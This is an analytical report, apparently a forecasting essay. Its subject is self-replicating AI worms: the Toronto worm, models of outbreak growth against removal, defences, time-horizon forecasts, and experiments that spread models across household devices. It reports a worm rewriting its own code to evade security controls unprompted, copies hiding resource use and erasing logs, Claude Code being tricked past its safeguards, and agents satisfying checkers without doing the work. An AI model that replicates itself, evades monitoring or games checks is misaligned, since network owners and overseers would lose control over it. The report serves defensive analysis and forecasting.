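Defenders often stop malware by blocking the specific technique it uses, but a worm with an AI model can try another. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls, although nobody had told it to. It could also attack newly published flaws, and Guan and colleagues think a worm could do this within hours of publication, before most organisations have installed the patch.

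The worm's ability to adapt is limited because its weights don't change as it spreads, so every copy has the same weaknesses. It succeeded 72% of the time at turning an ordinary login into an administrator's on the local machine, and 63% of the time at attacking network services. Its success rates for attacks on web applications, Windows privileges and passwords were between 34% and 49%. If defenders block its best methods, it will have to use weaker ones and will spread more slowly, though it may never stop completely. Anything a copy has learned is also lost with that copy unless it has already passed the information on.

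### Growth against removal

An outbreak grows if the worm makes copies faster than defenders remove them. Let D be the doubling time, the number of days the copies would take to double in number if nobody removed any. Let r be the removal rate, the share of existing copies that defenders eliminate per day. If both stay constant, the number of copies after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((ln 2 ÷ D − r) × t)

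where N₀ is the number at the start and ln 2 is about 0.693. The number grows only if ln 2 ÷ D is greater than r.

If the doubling time is three days, each copy makes 0.693 ÷ 3 = 0.231 new copies a day, or one every 4.3 days. The total doubles sooner than that because the new copies start copying too. If copies are removed at a constant daily rate r, they survive for 1 ÷ r days on average. When that average is below about 4.3 days, each copy makes fewer than one new copy, on average, before it is removed, and the outbreak shrinks.

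The table follows an outbreak that starts with 100 copies.

| Average survival of a copy | Trend | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | doubles every 3 days | about 102,000 |
| 10 days | doubles every 5.3 days | about 5,100 |
| 5 days | doubles every 22 days | about 250 |
| 4.3 days | steady | 100 |
| 3 days | halves every 6.8 days | about 5 |

Cutting copies' average survival from ten days to five makes the outbreak 20 times smaller after a month. Better detection therefore helps a lot when an outbreak is near the threshold, but much less when copies typically last for months.

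The three-day doubling time is only an example. Zhou and Freeman expect "a doubling time of days" for a small model on household devices. The Toronto worm took about five days to spread from one machine to half the network, or roughly one doubling every 30 hours. This conversion is crude because the growth was closer to linear than exponential and the worm had a ready supply of GPUs. On average, copies have to last about 1.44 times the doubling time, which is 43 hours for a worm that doubles every 30 hours.

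The formula treats all copies alike, which can make defence look more effective than it is. Suppose nine copies in ten land on well-run networks and last one day, while the tenth lands on a neglected machine and lasts 60 days. The average is 6.9 days, so with a three-day doubling time the outbreak would keep growing even though defenders were removing 90% of copies within a day.

Neither the doubling time nor the removal rate stays constant. The doubling time gets longer as the easy targets run out, and shorter if somebody gives the worm a faster model. Removals tend to come in bursts, because a security company that finds a reliable way to detect the worm can update millions of machines overnight. An outbreak that had been growing for weeks could then collapse in days, unless the worm changed enough to avoid detection.

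### What stopped earlier worms

In May 2017 the WannaCry worm reached more than 150 countries through a single Windows flaw, as Cheek (2026) recalls in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The first wave ended mostly through luck. Before doing anything else, the worm tried to contact a certain web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered it. Patching then protected the machines that were still vulnerable. An AI worm wouldn't have an off switch like this unless its maker put one in, and patching one flaw would only make it look for another.

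NotPetya, which struck a month later, is a better guide to what an AI worm might do. Attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used, and it caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide. It used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others. A company could therefore patch almost all of its computers and still lose them. Because patching doesn't stop a worm from using stolen passwords, NotPetya is a poor fit for Guan and colleagues' claim that patching the fixed set of flaws a worm relies on has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. Limiting which machines could reach one another and what each password gave access to was better protection. Those measures would also work against an AI worm, because they don't depend on knowing which flaw it will use.

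The Mirai botnet shows how malware can spread and persist on devices that nobody defends. In 2016 it took over several hundred thousand cameras, video recorders and routers by trying about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords. That October, attackers used Mirai to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and other sites hard to reach for hours. Restarting a device erased Mirai, which ran only in temporary memory, but another infected device could take it over again within minutes because the password was still the same.

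Three young men pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai, but they had already published its code and other people kept running new versions. Arrests would be even less useful against an AI worm that no longer needed its maker. Better passwords would help by removing the easiest targets. Britain banned universal default passwords on new devices in 2024, but old devices stay in use for years.

### Detecting the copies

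Copying a large model over a network is conspicuous. The biggest file that Palisade's agents copied was about 119 gigabytes, which takes at least 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit a second. In *A new AI-powered computer worm*, Goldman (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive-security specialist, thinks defenders still have an edge because security teams could notice such transfers. He warns that this edge will shrink as models get smaller.

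This method would already miss many copies, because machines that can't run the model receive only the small agent program. A worm that downloaded its weights from a public site would also be hard to notice in a company where engineers download models every day.

Running the model is probably harder to hide than moving it, because the worm has to keep running it. A busy GPU draws more power, gets hot and slows down its owner's work. Security teams already use signs like these to catch hidden cryptocurrency miners. A worm could run only at night or below full speed, but it would then grow more slowly. If running less stretched the doubling time from three days to nine, copies would have to survive for 13 days on average, instead of 4.3, to keep their number from falling. Guan and colleagues note that a worm with administrator rights could also conceal its use of the machine, which would let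 it avoid some of this slowdown.

The Toronto worm left many other traces that monitoring software could look for. Its copies contacted one another through unusual network ports, installed new login keys automatically, and tried the same passwords on machine after machine. A real attacker, though, could have the model erase evidence from the logs and imitate normal traffic.

### Patching, segmentation and defensive AI

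*'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) reports that patching one flaw isn't enough to stop a worm that can look for others. The title goes further and is too pessimistic. Each patch leaves the worm with fewer ways in, and if enough organisations patch enough flaws, its doubling time could become longer than its copies can survive.

The difficulty is patching flaws quickly. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security startup RunSybil, told Goldman that organisations patching at human speed will increasingly fall behind. Herbert-Voss also thinks money may not be the main problem, because most organisations already know of more flaws than they can fix and need to work out which ones would give an attacker control. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning disagrees, saying that security teams mostly know what to do but lack the budget. Both could easily be right about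 different organisations.

Rushed fixes can also break things. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. One bad update could shut down a hospital or a bank, so neither can install every update within hours.

Segmentation helps during the delay by dividing a network so that an intruder on one machine can reach only a few others. The Toronto network had no such divisions, which Guan and colleagues describe as the worst case. They also recommend checking every request for access, even those from inside the network. A worm could still find flaws in these barriers, but it would have to break through each one to spread further.

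Defenders can use AI for much of this work. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair flaws, and using automated tools to check that patches work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is already doing something similar by giving the company's Mythos model to organisations with critical software. Defenders have an advantage because they can use the best closed models, while a worm is limited to models whose weights it can obtain and run on stolen machines. However, these tools only help if someone is responsible for securing the machines. AI will therefore mostly shorten the life of copies on networks that are already well run, while copies on forgotten machines are the most likely to keep an outbreak going.

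### Are human criminals the nearer danger?

Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that replicating AI is probably less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and other ordinary attacks. He said the realistic worry is criminals using agents to speed up what they already do. Real attacks provide good evidence for this. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers tricked its Claude Code agent into ignoring its safeguards and used it to carry out 80–90% of the operations. Guan and colleagues report that people stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign. The attackers didn't need the model to copy itself because they could use it through Anthropic's service.

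Many criminals will still find it easier to use an AI company's model, which is better than one they could run on stolen machines and doesn't require copying a huge file across a victim's network. The main reason to use a worm instead is that the company can cut them off. A worm on stolen machines needs no account that a company could close, and its operator pays no bill, so it becomes more attractive as AI companies get better at catching abuse. Criminals are also the people most likely to release a replicating worm on purpose, so their use of AI is a reason to worry about replication as well as a more immediate problem.

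Watkins also thinks a model as powerful as Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate, because it needs so much hardware. That may be true of the largest models, but it's a weak objection to worms in general, since the Toronto worm ran on a model that fits on one GPU. McGraw called the Toronto result "bigger than Mythos" because an ordinary open-weight model can now keep looking for flaws until it finds one. David Lie, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, called the result a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, though his opinion isn't entirely independent, since Guan and colleagues thank him for feedback on their manuscript.

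O'Reilly's doubts are harder to answer. O'Reilly accepts that the ability is real and growing, but points out that companies have monitoring, authentication barriers and other controls that could change the outcome dramatically. Guan and colleagues reply that these limits apply to their prototype and not to the kind of threat it represents. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI worms are possible, but it doesn't show that one could last. No published experiment has measured how long copies survive when competent people are hunting them, so nobody can say which side of the threshold a real outbreak would be on.

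### Spread outside laboratories

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI system copying its own model from machine to machine outside a laboratory and continuing to spread. In October, Anthropic's researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). They were describing their own experiments, so the quote is little evidence about what other people may have built.

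The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against a large outbreak, because one would occupy thousands of GPUs and their owners would want them back. It's much weaker evidence against a small one, because a few dozen copies on neglected machines might look like an ordinary botnet. An investigator who found the agent program on a camera would not find the model there, because it would be running on another machine.

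## Projecting when the most capable models reach each stage

Without a test against active defenders, forecasters have to extrapolate a date for stage three. They usually choose a measure of ability that has risen steadily over time, fit a trend to the scores of past models, decide what score a model would need for the stage, and estimate when the trend will reach it.

If the measure doubles every D months, stands at H₀ today and has to reach H, then

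months to wait = D × log₂(H ÷ H₀)

Most of the public argument is about D, the doubling time. H matters about as much, and forecasters know far less about it.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check for success. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. The length of each of these tasks is the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts every task six times.

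METR next fits a curve to the results. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it, an agent's chance p of completing a task of length t follows

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where α is higher for more capable agents and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α ÷ β. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

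A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. An agent with this horizon succeeds at two-hour tasks about 50% of the time on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

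### How fast the horizons are growing

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours when it came out in November 2025. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

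METR published new results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. The earlier set of tasks had given a doubling time of 129 days (4.2 months), with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

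The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons on hacking tasks, which are closer to what a worm does. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether their results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

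Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The eight-month figure was weaker from the start because AISI offered it as an upper bound, but it still shows what a slowdown would look like.

AISI's horizons use an 80% success rate and limit the model to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was only 16 minutes. AISI says the limit understates what the models can do, and it allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger tests. But a worm running on a few stolen GPUs would also be limited in how much text it could generate, so the figures measured with the limit may be more realistic for self-replicating AI.

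### A broader measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. A score means little by itself, but the index can compare models that are too far apart in ability for any single test to compare. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use step-by-step reasoning.

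OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 at the start of that period, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 a week later. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's score would have reached about 167 by then, so the most capable models are about half a year ahead of that trend.

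The index also helps date the first two stages, because models with known scores have already passed them. Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 score 143, 150 and 155, and their success rates in the Palisade test were 6%, 16% and 81%. Index scores match success rates only loosely (GPT-5.4 scores 156 and had a 33% success rate), but the results suggest that frontier models became good at stage one in early 2026, even with a very large set of weights.

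The Toronto worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025, and no open-weight model from that year scores above 146.5 in Epoch's data. OpenAI's o3 was the first closed model to pass that score, in April 2025. If the index is even a rough guide to hacking ability, frontier models could have driven a stage-two worm more than a year before anyone published one, and only the harness was missing. Only stage three therefore needs a projection.

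### A worked example

If stage three needs a time horizon ten times longer than today's, the most capable models need 3.32 more doublings to reach it (2^3.32 ≈ 10). That would take about 16 months if each doubling takes 4.7 months, or 27 months if each takes eight. Counting from November 2026, they would reach stage three in March 2028 or February 2029.

Ten was an arbitrary choice, though. The next table starts from a horizon of one working week and varies both the doubling time and the length of task that stage three requires.

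| Horizon needed | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 4.7 months each | At 8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 0 | already reached | already reached | already reached |
| One working month (170 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| Ten working weeks (400 hours) | 3.3 | November 2027 | March 2028 | February 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | January 2029 | August 2030 |

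In the 4.7-month column, raising the requirement from a working month to a working year delays the date by 16 months. In the ten-week row, going from the fastest doubling time to the slowest delays it by 15 months. The choice of threshold therefore affects the date about as much as the full range of doubling times does. The table is also crude, because it applies AISI's doubling times, measured on hacking tasks at 80% success, to a starting point that METR measured mostly on software tasks at 50% success.

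### What stage three would require

There is a good argument that the time horizon needed for stage three is short. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can be shared out. Most of a worm's work can be shared out too, since each machine is a separate job that might take a human expert a few hours or a day, and no copy needs a record of what the others did. If that is all stage three takes, the most capable models had a long enough time horizon by February 2026.

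But the work of staying ahead of defenders is harder to divide up. Somebody or something has to notice that copies are disappearing, work out why, change the worm, and get the new version to the surviving copies before they are removed too. The people who run large botnets do this for months. For a worm that the whole security industry is hunting, a threshold between a working month and a working year seems more plausible than one of a day. At the two faster rates, that gives dates from mid-2027 to early 2029. The date would be earlier if a human maker kept updating the harness, because the model would have less to do by itself.

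AI companies publish thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the two main ones that bear on stage three aren't stated in hours. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which the 2025 version reserved for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra reaches this level. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a similar test.

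That is close to half of what stage three requires. A model at this level can probably break into the machines a worm would need, including ones with no known flaw. The threshold doesn't cover keeping copies running for weeks, which is a different skill. Still, the ability to break in is a reason to take the early dates in the table seriously, and to allow some chance that a frontier model with a good enough harness could already reach stage three.

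Anthropic's policy, as quoted by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets its threshold at the point where overall research progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and where AI plausibly explains the difference. The threshold doesn't measure whether a model could survive on the internet, but crossing it would shorten every wait in the table.

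### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Estimating a time horizon requires some tasks that the model fails. When it passes nearly all of them, the results barely constrain the curve for long tasks. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of about 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 17 months at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, which is as large as either effect in the table. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein insisted that people should take the warnings about noise in this measurement literally.

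Long tasks are expensive to build and to time. In January 2026 METR doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31, but it had human timings for only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI's hacking suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks of more than eight hours, at least 16% of those scored as successes were illegitimate, because the agent had found a way to satisfy the checker without doing the work.

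The trend is more reliable than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. A systematic error in those timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a projected date by about six months. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

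Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they estimated how hard each task was for AI models and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold rises. This is a reason to distrust trends that rely heavily on models from 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't cast doubt on the recent pace, since the leading models are now far above that range. The table assumes that difficulty keeps rising evenly between a week and a year, but whether it does is unknown.

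### Half the time isn't good enough for a long chain

A 50% success rate on each step is far too low for a long operation in which every step has to work. One of AISI's larger tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. If each step worked half the time and the attacker got one try at each, the whole attack would succeed about once in four billion attempts.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, Mythos would need a 98.4% success rate on each step, since 0.984 to the power 32 is about 0.6. GPT-5.5 would need 96.3%. A difference of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the overall success rate, which is why abilities that depend on long chains of steps can seem to arrive suddenly.

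Retries affect the overall success rate even more. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 32 in a row only 3% of the time. If it can notice each failure and try once more, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its overall rate to 72%. But retrying only helps when the failure was due to chance. GPT-5 always failed on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and no number of retries would have fixed those. On a defended network, a failed attempt may also set off an alarm.

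METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at about the same rate, and expects the same at higher reliability. If so, requiring more reliability delays the date when models reach a given task length by a fixed amount. For example, if the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, models reach any given length at 80% reliability about 2.3 doublings later, which is 11 months if each doubling takes 4.7 months. A worm can tolerate more failure than most long projects can, as the Toronto worm did with a success rate of 44% per attempt.

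### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and most real work has neither. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have released about agents doing real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict.

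Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

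A 33-fold gap is five doublings. Even if horizons on messy work grew as fast as those on benchmarks, they would reach any given length about two years later, and they appear to be growing more slowly in Naam's data. Applying this two-year delay to the whole table would push most of the dates into 2029 or later.

Only part of that delay seems right for a worm. Breaking into a machine and installing a model are very clean tasks, because it is easy to check whether the login works and whether the copy responds. AI companies can train models on such tasks by trial and error, the method that has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. Evading defenders is messier. A worm gets no signal that it has been noticed until its copies start to vanish, and what works against one security team may fail against the next. AISI's two simulated networks had no defenders, and the attacker started with a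 foothold inside. The institute is now adding active defences to its tests, and the results should be better evidence about stage three than current trends are.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

Published scores lag behind the true frontier. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and by August 2026 the list still had no horizon for GPT-5.5, released in April. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed training figures for one, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). A model can also change during testing. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI examined never finished the second of the institute's two simulated networks, but a later version completed both.

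The first model to reach stage three will therefore probably do so some months before outsiders can confirm it. This affects how much warning people get, but it needn't distort the forecast date of wide availability. Forecasters normally count the delay before open-weight models catch up from a closed model's public release, so a forecast that uses public dates throughout will be consistent. Adding that delay to an internal date would make the forecast too early.

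### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these projections assume a steady pace, but the pace at the frontier seems to be increasing. The most detailed outside study of one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. Progress accelerated 1.9-fold on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. Outsiders can't check the reasoning closely, because Anthropic redacted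 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, gives some support. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 on making a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up between two models released four months apart. However, the experiment tested only one well-defined task, of the kind that AI does best.

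Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern in September, and it aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

The doubling time of 3.6 months comes from recent models, so it already includes much of whatever speed-up AI has provided, and halving the waits in the table to account for that speed-up would be a mistake. Any further increase in pace would mainly shorten the waits for distant thresholds. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.7 months, a tenfold rise takes 14 months instead of 16, and a fiftyfold rise takes 21 instead of 27.

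In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back progress later. Davidson believes a twofold speed-up without any such limit rules out the strongest versions of this view but leaves milder ones plausible.

### Agreements to slow down

The companies could also choose to slow down. Pachocki has called for shared limits on AI development, warning that AI may greatly speed up the development of its successors as early as 2027. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that their suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

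Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity fails to measure much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks.

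For self-replication, that last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning is well suited to improving skills like hacking and installing software, so under a limit on perplexity these skills could keep improving as fast as before, or faster. The proposal also targets systems well beyond human ability, while a worm may need only the skill of a competent human intruder, applied on many machines at once. To change when the most capable models reach stage three, the companies would probably have to agree within the next year or so on a limit that covers hacking directly.

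## Model size and the hardware that can run a copy

A model skilled enough for stage three can still copy itself only to computers with enough memory to run it. The largest closed models are too big for almost any machine outside a data centre. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. A small model can fit on a gaming PC or a laptop, so far more machines can run it, and each copy takes less time to send. How far self-replicating AI can spread therefore depends partly on how soon small models can do what only large ones do now.

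### How much memory a copy needs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes (GB). Anyone with the weights can store each parameter less precisely, and at 4 bits the same model takes up 13.5 GB.

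| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB | a cheap single-board computer |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | an ordinary laptop |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | a good gaming PC |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB | one 80 GB data-centre GPU |
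| GLM-5.2 | about 744 billion | 1,490 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB | five or more such GPUs |

The last row assumes that GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5, the earlier model in its series. A closed model with 5 trillion parameters would need 2,500 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, and therefore more than 30 data-centre GPUs.

At 100 megabits a second, 13.5 GB takes 18 minutes to send and 372 GB takes more than eight hours. The smaller transfer is also much less conspicuous, since many video game downloads are larger.

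The formula gives a minimum, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Saxton, who put small models on a single-board computer, found that the 4-bit file of Gemma 3 1B was 768 MB, while the formula gives 500 MB. The 4-billion-parameter version would have needed about 3.6 GB, compared with 2 GB by the formula, and the computer had only 3 GB to spare.

A computer with enough memory to hold a model may still run it too slowly. For each token it writes, it has to read the weights it is using from memory. An ordinary desktop that reads 60 GB a second could write at most four or five tokens a second with a 13.5 GB model, while a top gaming GPU, which reads about 1,800 GB a second, could write more than a hundred. Many newer models are faster because they use only some of their weights for each token. Gemma 4 26B, for example, uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion.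 It still needs memory for all 26 billion, because the next token may use different ones.

### Fitting a model into less memory

Reducing the number of bits per parameter is called quantization. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software has to round the weights. It typically divides them into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If the 16 permitted values in one group run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. The scales also take up space. With one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, storage comes to 4.5 bits per parameter, and the 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 GB.

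The loss in quality from rounding is usually very small at 8 bits and modest at 4, but it grows quickly below that. Quantization needs no retraining, and free tools do it on ordinary computers, so whoever builds a worm can choose the size that suits the machines they want to infect.

A model that is still too large for one machine can run on several. A language model is a sequence of layers, so each machine can hold a few layers, run them and pass a small intermediate result to the next machine. The last machine produces a token, and the process repeats for the next token.

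Splitting a copy across several machines provides more memory but doesn't make a single answer any faster, because each machine has to wait for the one before it. It also makes the copy more fragile. If each device has a 1% chance per day of being switched off or cleaned, a copy on one device has a 94% chance of lasting six days, but a copy that needs 15 devices and has no spares has only a 40% chance.

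### Fifteen television boxes

In Anthropic's October 2026 study, Zhou and Freeman ran separate experiments, with different models, to test whether cheap household hardware can run a useful model and whether models can spread across such hardware.

The hardware demonstration split Gemma 4 26B across 15 off-brand Android television boxes, bought for about $55 each. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little for the whole model. Гоменюк (2026) explains in *Самореплицирующийся ИИ-червь от Anthropic заразил и использовал умные устройства* that each box held a small share of the layers. Гоменюк also reports that GLM-5.2 ran on the boxes, which can't be right because the 15 boxes have 60 GB of memory in total and GLM-5.2 would need about 372 GB even at 4 bits.

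Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 18 words a minute. That is too slow for a chatbot, but a worm could work at that speed, which amounts to about 34,000 tokens a day. The boxes could also be in different houses. If each of the 15 connections added a twentieth of a second, the speed would fall only to about 0.3 tokens a second. Connecting the boxes would be harder, because home routers often block incoming connections.

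The demonstration shows that about $825 worth of household electronics can run a fairly capable model. The researchers set up the devices themselves, so the demonstration isn't evidence that a model could take them over and connect them.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar devices

In another experiment, described in Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, acted as an agent and had to install and configure the software to run a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of the nine types tested. The agent worked out the installation for itself, whereas ordinary malware needs a version prepared in advance for each type of device.

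Red Code reports that when copies left notes for later ones, Qwen's success rate at the set-up task rose from about 45% in the early generations to 84% in later ones. A worm could therefore improve as it spread without any change to its weights, provided the notes survived. Advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, made no measurable difference, which suggests that Qwen's main problem was carrying out the work rather than a lack of good ideas.

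### The replication test

In the test on eight imitation Android devices, the worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. Stronger models could also complete every step. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

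As in the hardware-types experiment, the installed model was Llama 3.1 8B. GLM-5.2 didn't copy its own weights, which wouldn't have fitted on a device of this kind. Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, is much too weak to do the installing. A true household replicator must be both skilled enough to install itself and small enough to fit on the device, and none of the models tested was both.

The machines required no login because the researchers had left open the Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets developers control a device from another computer. Saxton notes that the researchers call the results an upper bound for this reason. Nolan reports that Kurtzer also objected that the researchers' software launched the AI programs, whereas a worm in the wild has to start its own copies.

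### How slowly it would spread

Red Code reports Zhou and Freeman's estimate that preparing devices takes 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma 4 26B. At 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma could write between 100,000 and 210,000 tokens in that time.

If those are times for a single device, the doubling time Zhou and Freeman expect, a matter of days, is realistic only when each device can hold a whole model. A group of 15 boxes sharing one copy of Gemma would have to capture 15 more before a second copy could run, which would take 44 to 94 days. Compressing the model to 4 bits to fit on five boxes would cut this to 15 to 31 days. Qwen3.5-9B doesn't quite fit on a 4 GB box even at 4 bits, so it would need at least two.

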